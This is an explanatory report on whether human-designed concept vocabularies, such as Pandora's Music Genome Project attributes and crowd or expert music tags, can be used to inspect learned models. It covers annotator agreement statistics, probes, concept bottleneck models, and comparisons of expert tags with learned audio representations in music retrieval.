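# Human-designed concept vocabularies as a means of inspecting learned models: evidence from music and audio retrieval

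## What is a concept vocabulary, and what would make one reliable?

A concept vocabulary is a fixed list of human terms, such as "swing feel" or "gritty vocals", that people use to describe a machine-learning model's inputs or internal states. The model represents each input as a vector of numbers, called an embedding or learned representation. The vector's dimensions are learned in training rather than chosen by a person, so they have no names. Anyone inspecting the model has to relate these numbers to words, and a list of agreed terms is the obvious way to do it. Music information retrieval, the field that builds software for searching, sorting and recommending recordings, has used expert lists alongside representations computed from data since about 2000, often for the same songs.

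*The Song Decoders* (Walker, 2010) describes how musicians employed by Pandora, an American internet radio company, score songs on hundreds of traits. They gave Stan Getz's solo in his recording of "These Foolish Things" 4 out of 5 for emotional intensity. They also score how busy the solo is and where the recording falls between accessible and avant-garde. When Walker typed in the title, Pandora played Don Byas's "I Don't Know Why" and listed the reasons for the choice: swing influences, a leisurely tempo, a tenor saxophone on both the theme and the solo, and an acoustic piano accompaniment.

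*Benchmarking Music Autotagging with MGPHot Expert Annotations vs. Generic Tag Datasets* (2025) compares several models that would instead describe the same recording with learned vectors. One of them, MERT, learned from 160,000 hours of audio by predicting masked stretches of sound. It turns a recording into a series of vectors. Averaging these over time gives one vector for the track, which might begin 0.12, −0.87, 0.03 and continue for hundreds more numbers.

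An inspector can listen to the solo and dispute the list's score of 4, or change that score and see whether Byas is still the match. With the embedding, she can measure how close Getz is to Byas and list other nearby songs, but she cannot identify a number that represents the saxophone, and probably no single number does. To find how the embedding represents the saxophone, she needs recordings already labelled "tenor saxophone", which requires a vocabulary. However, the embedding can capture features of the recording that the list has no term for.

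### Attributes, tags and AUC

An *attribute* is a term that trained experts apply under a written definition, often with a rating from 0 to 1, as in "vocal grittiness, 0.8". A *tag* is any short descriptive label on a recording, such as "seen live", whether an expert, a listener or a program added it. *Auto-tagging* means predicting tags or attributes from the audio alone. *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (2014) gives the example that a good system should add the tag "vocals" if there is singing in the music. *Collaborative filtering* treats two songs as similar when the same people choose them, without using the audio.

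Researchers usually score an auto-tagger by its AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots true positives against false positives. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen song with the tag ranks above a randomly chosen song without it. Suppose a program scores five songs for "swing", and songs A and C swing while B, D and E do not. There are six ways to pair a song that swings with one that doesn't, and the AUC is the fraction of those pairs in which the song that swings ranks higher.

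| Song | Swings? | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | no | 0.7 |
| C | yes | 0.6 |
| D | no | 0.3 |
| E | no | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the two swinging songs, A and C, with each of the other three, B, D and E, gives six pairs. The program ranks the swinging song higher in every pair except C and B, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

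When a tag is rare, a system can have a high AUC even if most of the songs it ranks highest lack the tag. If 20 songs in 2,000 carry a tag, each of them can outrank 95% of the songs without it and still rank below about a hundred of them. Tingle, Kim and Turnbull (2010) reported a similar result in *Exploring Automatic Music Annotation with “Acoustically-Objective” Tags*. Across 475 acoustic tags, their best system reached an average AUC of 0.85, but on average fewer than two of the ten songs it ranked highest for a tag carried it. That is still about twelve times better than a random ordering, and some of the apparent errors may be songs that deserved the tag but never got it.

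### Input, layer, lens

People put vocabularies to work in three different places, and what an inspector may conclude depends on which.

A vocabulary can serve as a model's *input*. In *Modeling Genre with the Music Genome Project*, Prockup, Ehmann and colleagues (2015) used 48 of Pandora's attributes, ten for rhythm and 38 for instruments, voices and overall sound, across more than a million pieces. For each genre they fitted a logistic regression, a model that adds up the ratings with a weight on each. The average AUC over their groups of genres was 0.93. An inspector knows exactly what went into such a model and can test the ratings one at a time. The swing rating alone, for example, distinguishes bebop from other music with an AUC of 0.95. A rating that predicts a genre well doesn't necessarily describe something the genre has, though. Back-beat strength is a good predictor of free jazz,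 and Prockup and colleagues suspect that this is because free jazz has no back-beat at all. Using a vocabulary this way also requires a person to rate every song first.

Prockup and colleagues also used the attributes as a layer between the audio and the genre prediction. They measured acoustic features from the audio, trained a separate model to estimate each attribute's rating from those features, and then predicted genre from the estimates alone. New songs need no human ratings, and the predictions still depend only on named scores. Machine-learning researchers now call this design a concept bottleneck model. In another version, they gave the genre model the raw acoustic features alongside the estimated attributes. This beat the raw features alone, but its predictions are no longer guaranteed to depend only on named attributes, because the model can also use the raw features directly.

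A vocabulary used as a *lens* is applied after training and does not change the model. In the 2025 benchmark, researchers froze each audio model, took one vector per track, and trained a small network, called a *probe*, to predict 58 expert attributes from that vector. The probes' root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error) was between 0.16 and 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale. That error is hard to judge without the spread of the ratings, because a probe can score well on an attribute that barely varies between songs by always predicting the average. The comparison between models is more informative. Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech, did poorly on ordinary music tags but ranked among the top three on the expert attributes because of its results on vocals and lyrics.

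The lens takes the least effort of these arrangements and works with any model whose activations one can record. It also guarantees the least, because a successful probe shows that the information is in the vector but not whether the model uses it.

### Four tests

Before an inspector relies on a vocabulary, four things ought to hold.

People have to *agree on how to apply the terms*. If one analyst rates a solo's emotional intensity 2 and another rates it 4, a model that reproduces either analyst's scores has learned that person's habits. Raw agreement, the share of labels that match, is a poor measure of this. If 95 of 100 songs contain no yodelling, two annotators who always write "no" will agree on all 100 without listening to any. The usual statistic, inter-annotator agreement, therefore normally corrects for matches expected by chance.

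The terms have to *cover what matters*. Coverage is the share of the relevant information that the vocabulary can express, and it depends on the task. Prockup and colleagues point out that tempo alone describes ballroom dance styles well but general music collections poorly. Reed and Lee (2007), in *A Study on Attribute-Based Taxonomy for Music Information Retrieval*, grouped about 3,100 songs by the similarity of their Pandora attribute lists. The largest group at the strictest setting they report had six songs, including ABBA's "Tiger", Big Star's "The Ballad of El Goodo" and No Doubt's "Simple Kind of Life". All six had a basic rock structure, mixed acoustic and electric instruments, vocal harmony and a major key. Those descriptions are accurate, but few listeners would call the songs interchangeable.

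The Brooklyn Rail's *Feature Creeps* (2014) makes an extreme version of this objection: the attributes that might make someone want to hear a song again form a list that is "effectively infinite". That seems right about taste. One Pandora user complained when a station he had started from Sarah McLachlan played Celine Dion. He conceded that the music fit the station, but objected because it was Celine Dion. No score for melody or timbre will capture that. An inspector, however, only needs the terms to cover whatever the model's decision depends on. That is less than everything that makes people love songs, though she usually cannot know in advance what it includes.

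The model has to use the concepts. A description in concepts is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's output. For example, a probe might detect "tenor saxophone" very accurately from a recommender's embedding while the recommender picks songs by the decade of the recording. Since the two go together in jazz, the description would look right for a long time. To test whether it is faithful, someone has to change the concept, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes.

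Finally, an overseer has to *make better decisions* with the terms than without them. Pandora shows listeners why it chose a song, but Walker found that the users he heard from cared whether the music was good and never talked about the attributes. Many did not know that the project behind them existed. So Pandora's popularity is not evidence that its explanations help anyone spot a mistake.

A vocabulary can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, people can agree on tempo by measuring it with a metronome, but their agreement doesn't improve the vocabulary's coverage.

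### How the music vocabularies came about

Tim Westergren, a jazz pianist who had been writing film music, began the Music Genome Project in 2000. He used to play songs to directors and translate their reactions into musicological terms, and he thought he could codify the procedure. With the musicologist Nolan Gasser, he drew up a list of traits for pop and rock, and later separate lists for jazz, hip-hop and electronica, world music, and classical. Westergren told US copyright royalty judges in 2014 that thirty analysts scored each song on 148 to 450 traits, depending on the genre, mostly from 1 to 5 (*Written Direct Testimony of Timothy Westergren*). A simple pop song took about 15 minutes.

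Much of the work goes into making people score alike. Pandora's *About The Music Genome Project* lists precisely defined terminology and redundant analysis among its methods. A visitor writing for Stanford CIS (2006) learned that new analysts, usually with a four-year music degree, trained for 40 to 50 hours in each genre before cataloguing alone. Trainees score the same song, compare results and repeat until the results are consistent. Famous examples anchor the scales: a trainee who wants to give a voice a 5 for gravel hears Tom Waits and thinks again. (Boing Boing (2014) reports that Waits's "Come On Up to the House" got a 1 for "Smooth or Silky".)

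Walker sat in on a session about Indian music, where a violinist's score of 3.5 for a melody's exoticism set off a discussion of what the word should mean for a raga. When an outside expert also gave 3.5 for the riskiness of the percussion, the violinist pumped his fist because he had written the same score. The method plainly produces agreement within the room, but the session doesn't show whether musicians outside it would give the same scores. Extending a fixed list also takes considerable work. Indian music needed 25 new traits, and the analysts had already spent six weeks on 650 of the roughly 3,000 pieces the service wanted before launch.

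Most of this work is private, and researchers have seen only parts of it. Prockup and colleagues, some of them at Pandora, worked with ratings on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and converted an attribute to a yes-or-no label when nearly all its ratings were at one end or the other. In May 2025, Oramas, Gouyon and colleagues released *MGPHot*, which contains ratings for songs that appeared on the Billboard Hot 100 between 1958 and 2022. The 58 attributes fall into seven groups: rhythm, compositional focus, harmony, instrumentation, sonority, vocals and lyrics. Oramas and colleagues used them to date three major upheavals in American chart music to 1964, 1983 and 2016. The release has no audio, but the 2025 benchmark supplied links to YouTube copies. Of these copies, 56% came from official sources, and for some of the others a model may be given a different version from the one the analyst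 rated.

Fifteen years earlier, Tingle and colleagues had instead built Swat10k, also known as CAL10K, from descriptions on Pandora's public website, such as "four-on-the-floor beats" and "prominent use of the organ". They called the tags "acoustically objective", meaning that experts can apply them consistently. For this they relied on Pandora's claim that its analysts agree, and did not measure agreement themselves. Each song has between 2 and 25 of the 475 acoustic tags. The labelling is *weak*, in that the tags listed for a song apply to it, but the website may have left out others that also apply. A probe trained on these labels can therefore be penalised for correctly detecting an organ that the website did not list.

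University researchers who could not afford Pandora's method tried cheaper ones, which Turnbull, Barrington and Lanckriet compared in *Five Approaches to Collecting Tags for Music*. In their own survey, CAL500, at least three students without expert training reviewed each song using a fixed list of tags. For a strict standard, they counted a tag as true only when at least 80% of a song's reviewers had chosen it, which means all three when there were three reviewers. The labelling is *strong* because the reviewers considered every tag for every song, so a missing tag means they rejected it rather than overlooked it. But many of the tags describe emotions or occasions for listening, on which people differ.

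Games can collect tags from players without paying them. In Tag a Tune, the source of the MagnaTagATune collection, two players describe a clip in their own words, see each other's descriptions and guess whether they are hearing the same clip. A tag counts once at least two players have entered it independently. This favours obvious tags such as "drums" or "singer" over specific ones such as "delta blues", which a stranger is less likely to enter. *Music Classification* (Won, Spijkervet and Choi, 2021) adds that the tags contain synonyms and that the music all comes from one marketplace for independent artists.

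The loosest vocabulary is the set of free tags that listeners type into Last.fm, a music website. By early 2007 its users had created 960,000 different tags, including misspellings, notes to self such as "seen live" and words like "progressive" that mean several things. The Million Song Dataset, a standard research collection, has Last.fm tags for about half a million tracks, and more distinct tags than tagged tracks. "Rock" is applied to 101,071 tracks and "classical", the 71st most popular tag, to 11,913. Researchers commonly keep only the top 50 tags, which leaves a vocabulary smaller than MGPHot's. Tag coverage also depends on how famous a song is. Turnbull and colleagues looked up their 500 survey songs on Last.fm, pooled song and artist tags and matched synonyms. They could fill in 23% of the possible song-tag pairs, but only 3% for a subset of 87 obscure songs.

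The nearest equivalent for sound in general is AudioSet, which Google released in 2017. Gemmeke, Freedman and Lawrence (2017), in *Audio Set*, arranged its classes in a hierarchy based on the research literature and their own curation, so kinds of music sit in the same tree as animal noises and household sounds. Software found candidate YouTube clips for each class from their metadata and content, and listeners confirmed or rejected the label. This takes far less work than asking open questions, but a sound that the software misses has little chance of being labelled. Google Research's *Announcing AudioSet* describes a review of ten clips for most classes, which found inaccurate labels in a significant number of classes, including "Dribble".

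| Collection | Who applies the terms | Size | Terms | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Genome Project | trained analysts | over 1 million pieces by 2015 | 148 to 450 per song | Prockup and colleagues; Westergren |
| MGPHot | the same analysts | over 21,000 songs | 58 | Oramas and colleagues |
| Swat10k / CAL10K | the same analysts, via Pandora's website | 10,870 songs | 475 acoustic, 153 genre | Tingle and colleagues |
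| CAL500 | at least three students per song | 500 songs | 174 | Turnbull and colleagues |
| MagnaTagATune | pairs of players | 25,863 clips from 5,405 tracks | 188 | Won and colleagues |
| Last.fm tags in the Million Song Dataset | any listener | 505,216 tracks | 522,366 | Won and colleagues |
| AudioSet | people checking clips that software nominated | 2,084,320 clips | 632 | Google's *A large-scale dataset of manually annotated audio events* |

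Controlling the terms in a vocabulary is expensive. Turnbull and colleagues report that Pandora annotated more than 600,000 songs between 2000 and 2007, at 20 to 30 minutes each, which comes to between 200,000 and 300,000 hours of skilled listening, or more than a hundred working years. Last.fm got more tags on more songs for the price of running a website, but it did not control what the tags meant. CAL500 kept control at low cost by staying very small. For inspecting a model, control probably matters more than size. A probe needs perhaps a few thousand examples of a concept, but if the tag is ambiguous, as "progressive" is, the inspector cannot tell which meaning the probe has found.

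### Why music, and where it may not carry over

Expert annotation on this scale is rare. Two decades after the project began, Pandora still employed people to listen to songs and score them, and the collection contained several million songs. *End-to-end learning for music audio tagging at scale* (2017) used 1.2 million songs, each with 139 expert annotations. An outsider can also check much of the vocabulary by ear, for example by listening for whether a tenor saxophone plays the solo.

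Music services also record when listeners skip songs or press thumbs up or thumbs down. This record doesn't depend on the concept vocabulary. Most tests of interpretability lack such a record, and few people who probe language models have one. Westergren told the judges that if song B is the closest match to song A on the traits, but people who start a station from A keep rejecting B, Pandora may stop playing B on that station. Each such override shows that the scores were wrong or that the list of traits lacked something listeners cared about.

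The analogy is limited because musicians had names for syncopation and minor keys long before anyone built a model of music, and analysts apply those names to recordings they can replay. Someone inspecting another model may want words for its internal states, but those states have no established vocabulary, and people can't resolve disagreements about the words by listening to them.

The music lists also centre on Western music. Prockup and colleagues say that their attributes keep one meaning across genres "in western music". *GlobalMood* (2025), which gathers 1,180 songs from 59 countries, criticizes existing mood data for relying mostly on Western songs and terms derived from English. If a list made for Western music needs new entries to describe a raga, any list will probably be hard to apply to a model trained on material the list wasn't made for.

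Mistakes also matter less for Pandora than for an overseer looking for a rare and serious failure. When Pandora's traits lead to a bad recommendation, a listener skips a song, so a vocabulary that works on average is good enough for the business. The overseer needs the terms to be reliable in the rare cases, which barely affect an average.

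## Do annotators agree on what the concepts mean?

Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, listen to the same 100 songs and mark each one yes or no for "gritty vocals".

| | Ben says yes | Ben says no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says yes | 20 | 10 |
| Ann says no | 10 | 60 |

They give the same answer for 80 songs, so their raw agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen even if neither of them listened. Each says yes to 30% of the songs. If they handed out those answers at random, they would both say yes to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the songs and both say no to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes 58% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two annotators, subtracts the chance agreement and divides by the most they could have gained over it:

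κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. For the same raw agreement, rare terms get a lower kappa. If Ann and Ben had both said yes to only 2 songs and both said no to 78, with 10 disputed songs each way as before, they would still agree on 80 songs. But they would agree on about 79 by chance alone, so kappa would be 0.05.

A detector that copies Ann's labels perfectly matches Ben's on only 80 songs. No detector can match both annotators on any of the 20 disputed songs, so its average score against the two cannot exceed 90. A detector that scores 95 against Ann's labels must match hers on at least 15 of the disputed songs, so it has learned something about how Ann labels songs as well as something about grit.

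With more than two annotators, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also copes with missing ratings and with scales:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average penalty over pairs of ratings of the same song. Expected disagreement is the average penalty over pairs drawn from all the ratings, regardless of song. For yes-or-no labels, the penalty is 1 for a mismatch, and Ann and Ben get an alpha of 0.53, almost the same as their kappa. For ratings from 1 to 5, the penalty can be the squared difference, so a 2 and a 4 are penalized four times as much as a 3 and a 4. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is that an alpha of 0.8 is good and that even tentative conclusions are unsafe below 0.667. A common scale for kappa is more lenient, and values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair".

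### Chords

Chords should be an easy case because musicians have a precise notation for them. For *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music*, Koops, de Haas and colleagues (2019) hired two professional guitarists and two professional pianists to transcribe the chords of 50 American chart songs by ear. The researchers asked them to label every beat with what they would play in a band, then compared each pair of transcriptions at several levels of detail.

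| What has to match | Average agreement (share of the song) |
|---|---|
| Root (the note the chord is built on) | 0.76 |
| Root, and whether the chord is major or minor | 0.73 |
| The same, plus which note is in the bass | 0.67 |
| Chord including any seventh | 0.60 |
| Chord including any seventh, plus the bass note | 0.54 |
| Full four-note chord, plus the bass note | 0.52 |

The people and the songs are the same in every row, so the drop in agreement comes entirely from asking for finer distinctions. Anyone who adds terms to a vocabulary to improve its coverage should expect agreement to fall in the same way. The musicians used 290 different labels between them, and only 56 appeared in all four sets of transcriptions.

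Surprisingly, average agreement about the root was only 0.005 on the worst song. Koops and colleagues suspected that some recordings were out of tune, which could shift one person's labels by a semitone, but they found no link between tuning and agreement. Their example from Rick James's "Super Freak" is more informative. In one passage, the bass guitar riff suggests a chord on D and the piano part suggests a chord on A. Guitarists and pianists each tended to write down the chords of their own instrument.

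Merging several opinions into a consensus doesn't necessarily resolve disagreement, because the consensus can amount to one more opinion. The Billboard data set, a standard reference and the source of the 50 songs, reconciles two experts' transcriptions of each song. The four musicians matched this consensus on 77% of chord roots, hardly more than they matched one another.

On one Billboard test set, the best chord-recognition program of 2017 did better than the professionals, matching the reference on 0.86 of roots. Koops and colleagues conclude that such programs have passed a "subjectivity ceiling" and now fit particular annotators' habits. The comparison is rough, because the test set also includes other songs and the professionals were told to write what suited their own instruments, which encourages variety. Still, a program that agrees with one reference more than professionals agree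 with it or with each other has probably learned the annotators' conventions as well as how to recognize chords.

People who work together can reach much higher agreement than 0.76. Koops and colleagues cite an earlier pair of researchers who agreed on 94.4% of roots after discussing their transcriptions and correcting what they considered errors. That procedure resembles Pandora's training sessions, and it also leaves doubt about whether outsiders would agree.

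### Similarity, structure and genre

People agree much less about musical similarity, which music recommenders depend on. In 2006 MIREX, an annual contest for music-analysis programs, had three people grade from 0 to 10 how similar the songs were in each pair that a program had judged similar. *On inter-rater agreement in audio music similarity* (Flexer, 2014) reports correlations between the graders of only 0.37 to 0.43, so one person's grades explained about a sixth of the variation in another's. When one grader gave a pair 9 or more, the other two gave it 6.54 on average. Pairs that one grader put below 1 got an average of almost 3 from the others.

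In *The Problem of Limited Inter-rater Agreement in Modelling Music Similarity*, Flexer and Grill (2016) treat that 6.54 as an upper limit on a program's score, because even a program that always found songs one listener considers nearly perfect matches would average about 65 out of 100 with other listeners. The program that won the MIREX task in 2009 scored 64.58, and no later winner beat it. MIREX dropped the task in 2015 because only Flexer's team wanted to enter, with the same program for the seventh year.

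A program could exceed the 6.54 ceiling by returning only pairs that all three graders rated highly, though such pairs may be rare. Flexer and Grill also pooled the 2009 program's results over all the years it competed, and its average was about nine points below its peak, so the 2009 score may have been luck. Still, the low agreement shows that the contest's scores could no longer separate a better program from one that was lucky in its graders and songs.

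The graders probably disagreed in part because the instructions said only that the songs should "sound similar", which one grader may take to mean the beat and another the singer. In the same contest, graders who judged melodic similarity reached a kappa of 0.37, against 0.21 for overall similarity. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre separately. In the study, 83 people, most of them experienced or professional musicians, heard sets of three short clips and judged which of two clips, if either, matched the third in each attribute. Across 300 sets, raw agreement was highest for melody, at 81.6%, and lowest for harmony, at 75.0%. Kappa was about 0.60 for melody and between 0.32 and 0.47 for voice.

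Specific questions probably explain only some of the agreement. Most of the sets contained a pair chosen in advance as a cover version or a suspected plagiarism, where a match is easy to hear, and Batlle-Roca and colleagues warn that agreement may fall on randomly paired clips. Agreement was much lower on the 120 sets they built with an AI music generator, where kappa was at most 0.19 and listeners mostly answered "neither". The researchers attribute this to audible artefacts from their generation method. Agreement measured on ordinary recordings may therefore not hold on strange ones, which are often the inputs that someone inspecting a model most wants to understand.

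Musical structure, meaning where a piece divides into sections and which sections repeat, shows what a written guide can do. For the SALAMI database, Smith, Burgoyne and colleagues (2011), in *Design and Creation of a Large-Scale Database of Structural Annotations*, hired eight graduate students in music theory or composition. They gave them a guide and a closed list of 20 words for the roles of sections, and revised the rules at regular meetings during a six-week trial. Over 974 pairs of annotations, the students' boundaries between large sections matched to within half a second with an F-measure of 0.69. (The F-measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of one person's boundaries that the other also marked with the reverse.)

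Part of the remaining disagreement was about scale. One student might mark a verse as a single section where another marked four short phrases. Comparing one student's large sections with another's small sections gave an F-measure of only 0.38. Because the format required everyone to mark both levels, Smith and colleagues could look for the best match at either level, which raised the F-measure to 0.80. They found that agreement depended little on genre, but Flexer and Grill, who later analysed SALAMI's data, found lower agreement for classical and world music than for popular music and jazz.

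*The AcousticBrainz Genre Dataset* (Bogdanov, Porter and colleagues, 2019) compares genre labels between communities rather than between individual annotators. It collects labels for about two million recordings from four sources. AllMusic and Discogs have fixed genre lists maintained by experts and enthusiasts, while Last.fm and Tagtraum gather free tags from ordinary users. AllMusic divides music into 21 genres and 745 subgenres, and Discogs into 15 genres and 300 subgenres. The researchers compared sources by estimating how much uncertainty about a recording's labels in one source remains once its labels in another are known. By that measure, AllMusic and Discogs were the least alike, and Last.fm and Tagtraum were the most alike.

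The two expert taxonomies matched each other less closely than the two user taxonomies did. Part of this difference is an artefact, since AllMusic's huge list is hard to predict from any other, and Bogdanov and colleagues built both user taxonomies with the same algorithm and cleaned them by hand. But the two expert taxonomies were also the furthest apart when the comparison left out subgenres. Experts within an institution that shares definitions seem to agree, while two institutions can each use "folk" consistently and mean different things by it.

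### Emotion

In *Joyful for you and tender for us*, Gómez-Cañón, Cano and colleagues (2020) asked 126 listeners to rate 22 excerpts, mostly pop and rock, for eleven emotions on a five-point scale. Listeners rated the emotion the music expressed, and the survey explained how this differs from what a listener feels. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was highest for tenderness (0.40), followed by joy and peace (both 0.37) and anger (0.36). It was much lower for fear (0.17), surprise (0.08) and transcendence (0.06). All of these values are below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions, and agreement on transcendence was close to chance.

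The survey ran in Spanish, English, German and Mandarin, with synonyms that native speakers had checked. Ratings followed similar patterns in all four languages only for joy and peace. Alpha for tenderness was 0.58 in the German group and 0.31 in the Spanish group, although the German group had only 17 people. Listeners with above-average musical training agreed more on every emotion. An earlier study of Beethoven's "Eroica" had found the opposite for several emotions. Gómez-Cañón and colleagues suggest that experts in classical music attend to subtler cues, while pop conveys its mood through tempo and words. Listeners who understood the lyrics agreed more about joy but less about anger.

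Trained singing judges also have trouble agreeing. In *Singing Timbre Popularity Assessment Based on Multimodal Large Foundation Model* (2025), two experts scored the same 30 performances and gave identical scores 44% of the time for breath control and 28% for emotional expression, uncorrected for chance. Their scores were within one point of each other 70 to 90% of the time, so they mostly shared a rough ranking even when their exact scores differed.

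### From most to least agreed

The studies used different people, music and scales, so small differences in the table below mean little.

| Concept | Kappa or alpha | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Root of a chord | above 0.67 | Koops and colleagues |
| Root and major or minor third | 0.63 | Koops and colleagues |
| Which clip matches in melody | about 0.60 | Batlle-Roca and colleagues |
| Full four-note chord with bass note | 0.42 | Koops and colleagues |
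| Which clip matches in voice | 0.32 to 0.47 | Batlle-Roca and colleagues |
| Tenderness, joy, peace, anger | 0.36 to 0.40 | Gómez-Cañón and colleagues |
| Melodic similarity | 0.37 | Flexer |
| Sadness, tension, power | 0.29 to 0.33 | Gómez-Cañón and colleagues |
| Overall similarity | 0.21 | Flexer |
| Bitterness, fear | 0.17 to 0.20 | Gómez-Cañón and colleagues |
| Surprise, transcendence | 0.06 to 0.08 | Gómez-Cañón and colleagues |

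Annotators agree most on notes, less on basic emotions, and least on subtle emotions and questions whose subject is left to the listener. The table omits the Music Genome Project because Pandora's claim that its analysts agree can't be converted into a kappa. Judging by the other rows, agreement is probably high for "tenor saxophone" and much lower for "emotional intensity". A single figure for the whole vocabulary would hide that difference, so anyone who publishes a concept vocabulary should report agreement for each term.

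### Why they disagree, and what a guideline can fix

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which deals with labelled text, traces disagreement between annotators to poor task design, ambiguous items, and differences in perspective. It counts careless work as a design fault. For music, it seems better to treat annotator error separately from task design, because the remedy is different.

Better guidelines can fix vague definitions. Annotators agreed more on vague terms like "sounds similar" and "section" when researchers specified which aspect of the music or which timescale they meant. Pandora similarly clarifies its rating scales with reference recordings, such as Tom Waits for a gravelly voice.

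Annotators can also disagree because of *ambiguity in the music*. The opening chord of the Beatles' "A Hard Day's Night" has at least half a dozen published labels. George Harrison, who played on it, called it an F with a G on top and said to ask Paul McCartney about the bass note. Distortion can also create ambiguity. A rock guitarist's power chord has only two notes, but the overtones may suggest a third note that makes it sound major. A guideline can require annotators to write "power chord" in such cases. This will increase agreement, but the chord will be as ambiguous as before, and a probe trained on the labels will learn the rule along with the sound.

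*Training and culture* explain why guitarists and pianists differed on "Super Freak", and probably explain some of the gaps between survey languages. A project can reduce these differences by hiring annotators with similar backgrounds and training them together, but any agreement it then finds applies only to annotators with that background.

That leaves *error*, which includes slips, fatigue and mood. Asking the same person twice gives an estimate of it. *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation* (Flexer, Lallai and Rašl, 2021) reports a similarity test repeated after two weeks, with participants of similar age and musical background. Participants agreed more with their own earlier answers than with each other's, which means that much of the disagreement between people is stable and personal. Their own answers still varied between sessions, and their mood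 on the day made a difference. Written rules do little to reduce this kind of error. Repeat ratings help, as do test items with obvious answers, which Batlle-Roca and colleagues used to exclude unreliable participants.

### Noise or information

According to *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), the traditional view is that each item has one true label and disagreement is noise around it. On this view, Ann and Ben's 20 disputed songs need a third annotator to break the tie, and how often Ann and Ben agree limits the accuracy anyone can measure. Above that limit, higher accuracy may only mean that the model imitates whoever wrote the labels more closely. In the singing study, for example, a model trained on both experts' scores matched the first expert more closely than the second expert did. The study concludes that a single true score is "a statistical fiction".

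Other researchers treat the disagreement as data. *Harmonic Subjectivity in Popular Music* describes a chord recogniser that Koops, de Haas and others had built on this principle by 2017. The recogniser learns one shared representation of the audio from several people's transcriptions, then produces a separate set of chord labels for each person. Each annotator's personalised labels were more satisfactory than those from the same system trained on a single reference. Gómez-Cañón and colleagues applied the idea to groups of annotators. A classifier trained on ratings from people who understood the lyrics did slightly better than one trained on everyone's ratings, raising the F-measure by about 0.06, but grouping people by taste or training brought no consistent gain. The study used only 22 excerpts, so the result is at most suggestive.

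Recent work on music has mostly focused on recording the disagreement. Batlle-Roca and colleagues recorded how listeners' votes split on each set of clips as a score between −1 and 1. If three of four listeners choose clip B and the fourth chooses neither, the score is 0.75, whereas a majority vote would record only B. They found that no single software measure of similarity follows these scores for all five attributes. Researchers on text have gone further by modelling the disagreement. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) surveys systems that learn a vector for each annotator or predict the whole spread of labels, and proposes predicting only whether people will disagree about an item. *Beyond Majority Voting* describes "jury learning", in which the user of a system chooses whose judgements it should reflect.

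Whether disagreement between annotators is noise depends on its cause. Averaging removes the noise from careless mistakes. But if guitarists and pianists consistently hear different chords, averaging produces a label that neither group would give. Averages also hide how people's ratings differed. A grit score of 0.5 could come from ten people who all find a voice moderately gritty, or from five who find it very gritty and five who hear no grit, and a probe trained on the averages learns to output 0.5 for both. With the individual ratings, an inspector can tell these cases apart. She can also train a separate probe on each annotator's labels and see which songs the probes disagree on. Both uses require a data set that keeps each person's answers, but from 2007 MIREX had only one person grade each pair for similarity, instead of several.

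## Did expert attributes or learned representations work better in music retrieval?

In a direct comparison from 2011, expert tags clearly outperformed descriptions computed from audio, though audio descriptions were crude at the time. Learned representations have improved greatly since then, and researchers now use expert attributes mainly to train and test them.

Several kinds of human knowledge are involved here, and they fared differently, so this isn't simply a case of human knowledge losing to machine learning. *Expert labels* record what trained people heard in a song. *Hand-designed features* are formulas that engineers write to summarise an audio signal without anyone having to listen to it. The most common are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a dozen or so numbers that describe the tone colour of a few hundredths of a second of sound. *Musical assumptions* are choices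 about the structure of a network, such as giving it long filters because rhythms unfold over time.

### Expert tags against audio

*Learning content similarity for music recommendation* (McFee, Barrington and Lanckriet, 2011) ranked about 2,100 songs by their similarity to a query song. It judged the rankings against the listening records of 359,347 Last.fm users, counting someone as an artist's listener after ten plays. The similarity of two artists was the number of people who listened to both, divided by the number who listened to at least one. If one artist has 200 listeners, another has 300 and they share 100, the similarity is 100/400, or 0.25. The right answers for a query were all the songs by the ten artists most similar to the query's artist, about 37 songs on average. The AUC is the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one.

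The songs came from CAL10K, so Pandora's analysts had already tagged them. To describe the audio, McFee and colleagues cut recordings into 23-millisecond frames and computed each frame's MFCCs and how they were changing. They grouped about 1.1 million frames into 1,024 typical sounds, called codewords, and represented each song by the share of its frames closest to each codeword. This records which sounds occur but almost nothing about their order, so shuffling a song's bars would barely change its description.

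Ranking songs by the ordinary distance between these lists gave an AUC of 0.680. The researchers then learned a better distance from the listening data:

d(q, x) = √( (q − x)ᵀ W (q − x) )

Here q and x are the lists for two songs, and W is a square table of weights. If W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is the ordinary distance. Other values make some differences count more. Suppose only two codewords vary, and the query has the fractions (0.4, 0.1). Song A, which shares the query's audience, has (0.4, 0.5), and song B, which doesn't, has (0.1, 0.1). The ordinary distances are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, so B wrongly ranks first. If W gives the first codeword a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 1/4, the distances become 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, and A ranks first. Entries off the diagonal weight combinations of codewords.

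To choose W, the algorithm uses each training song as a query. The ranking with all the right answers on top should score higher than any other ranking, by a margin that grows with how bad the other ranking is. No W achieves this for every query, so the algorithm balances reducing violations against keeping W simple.

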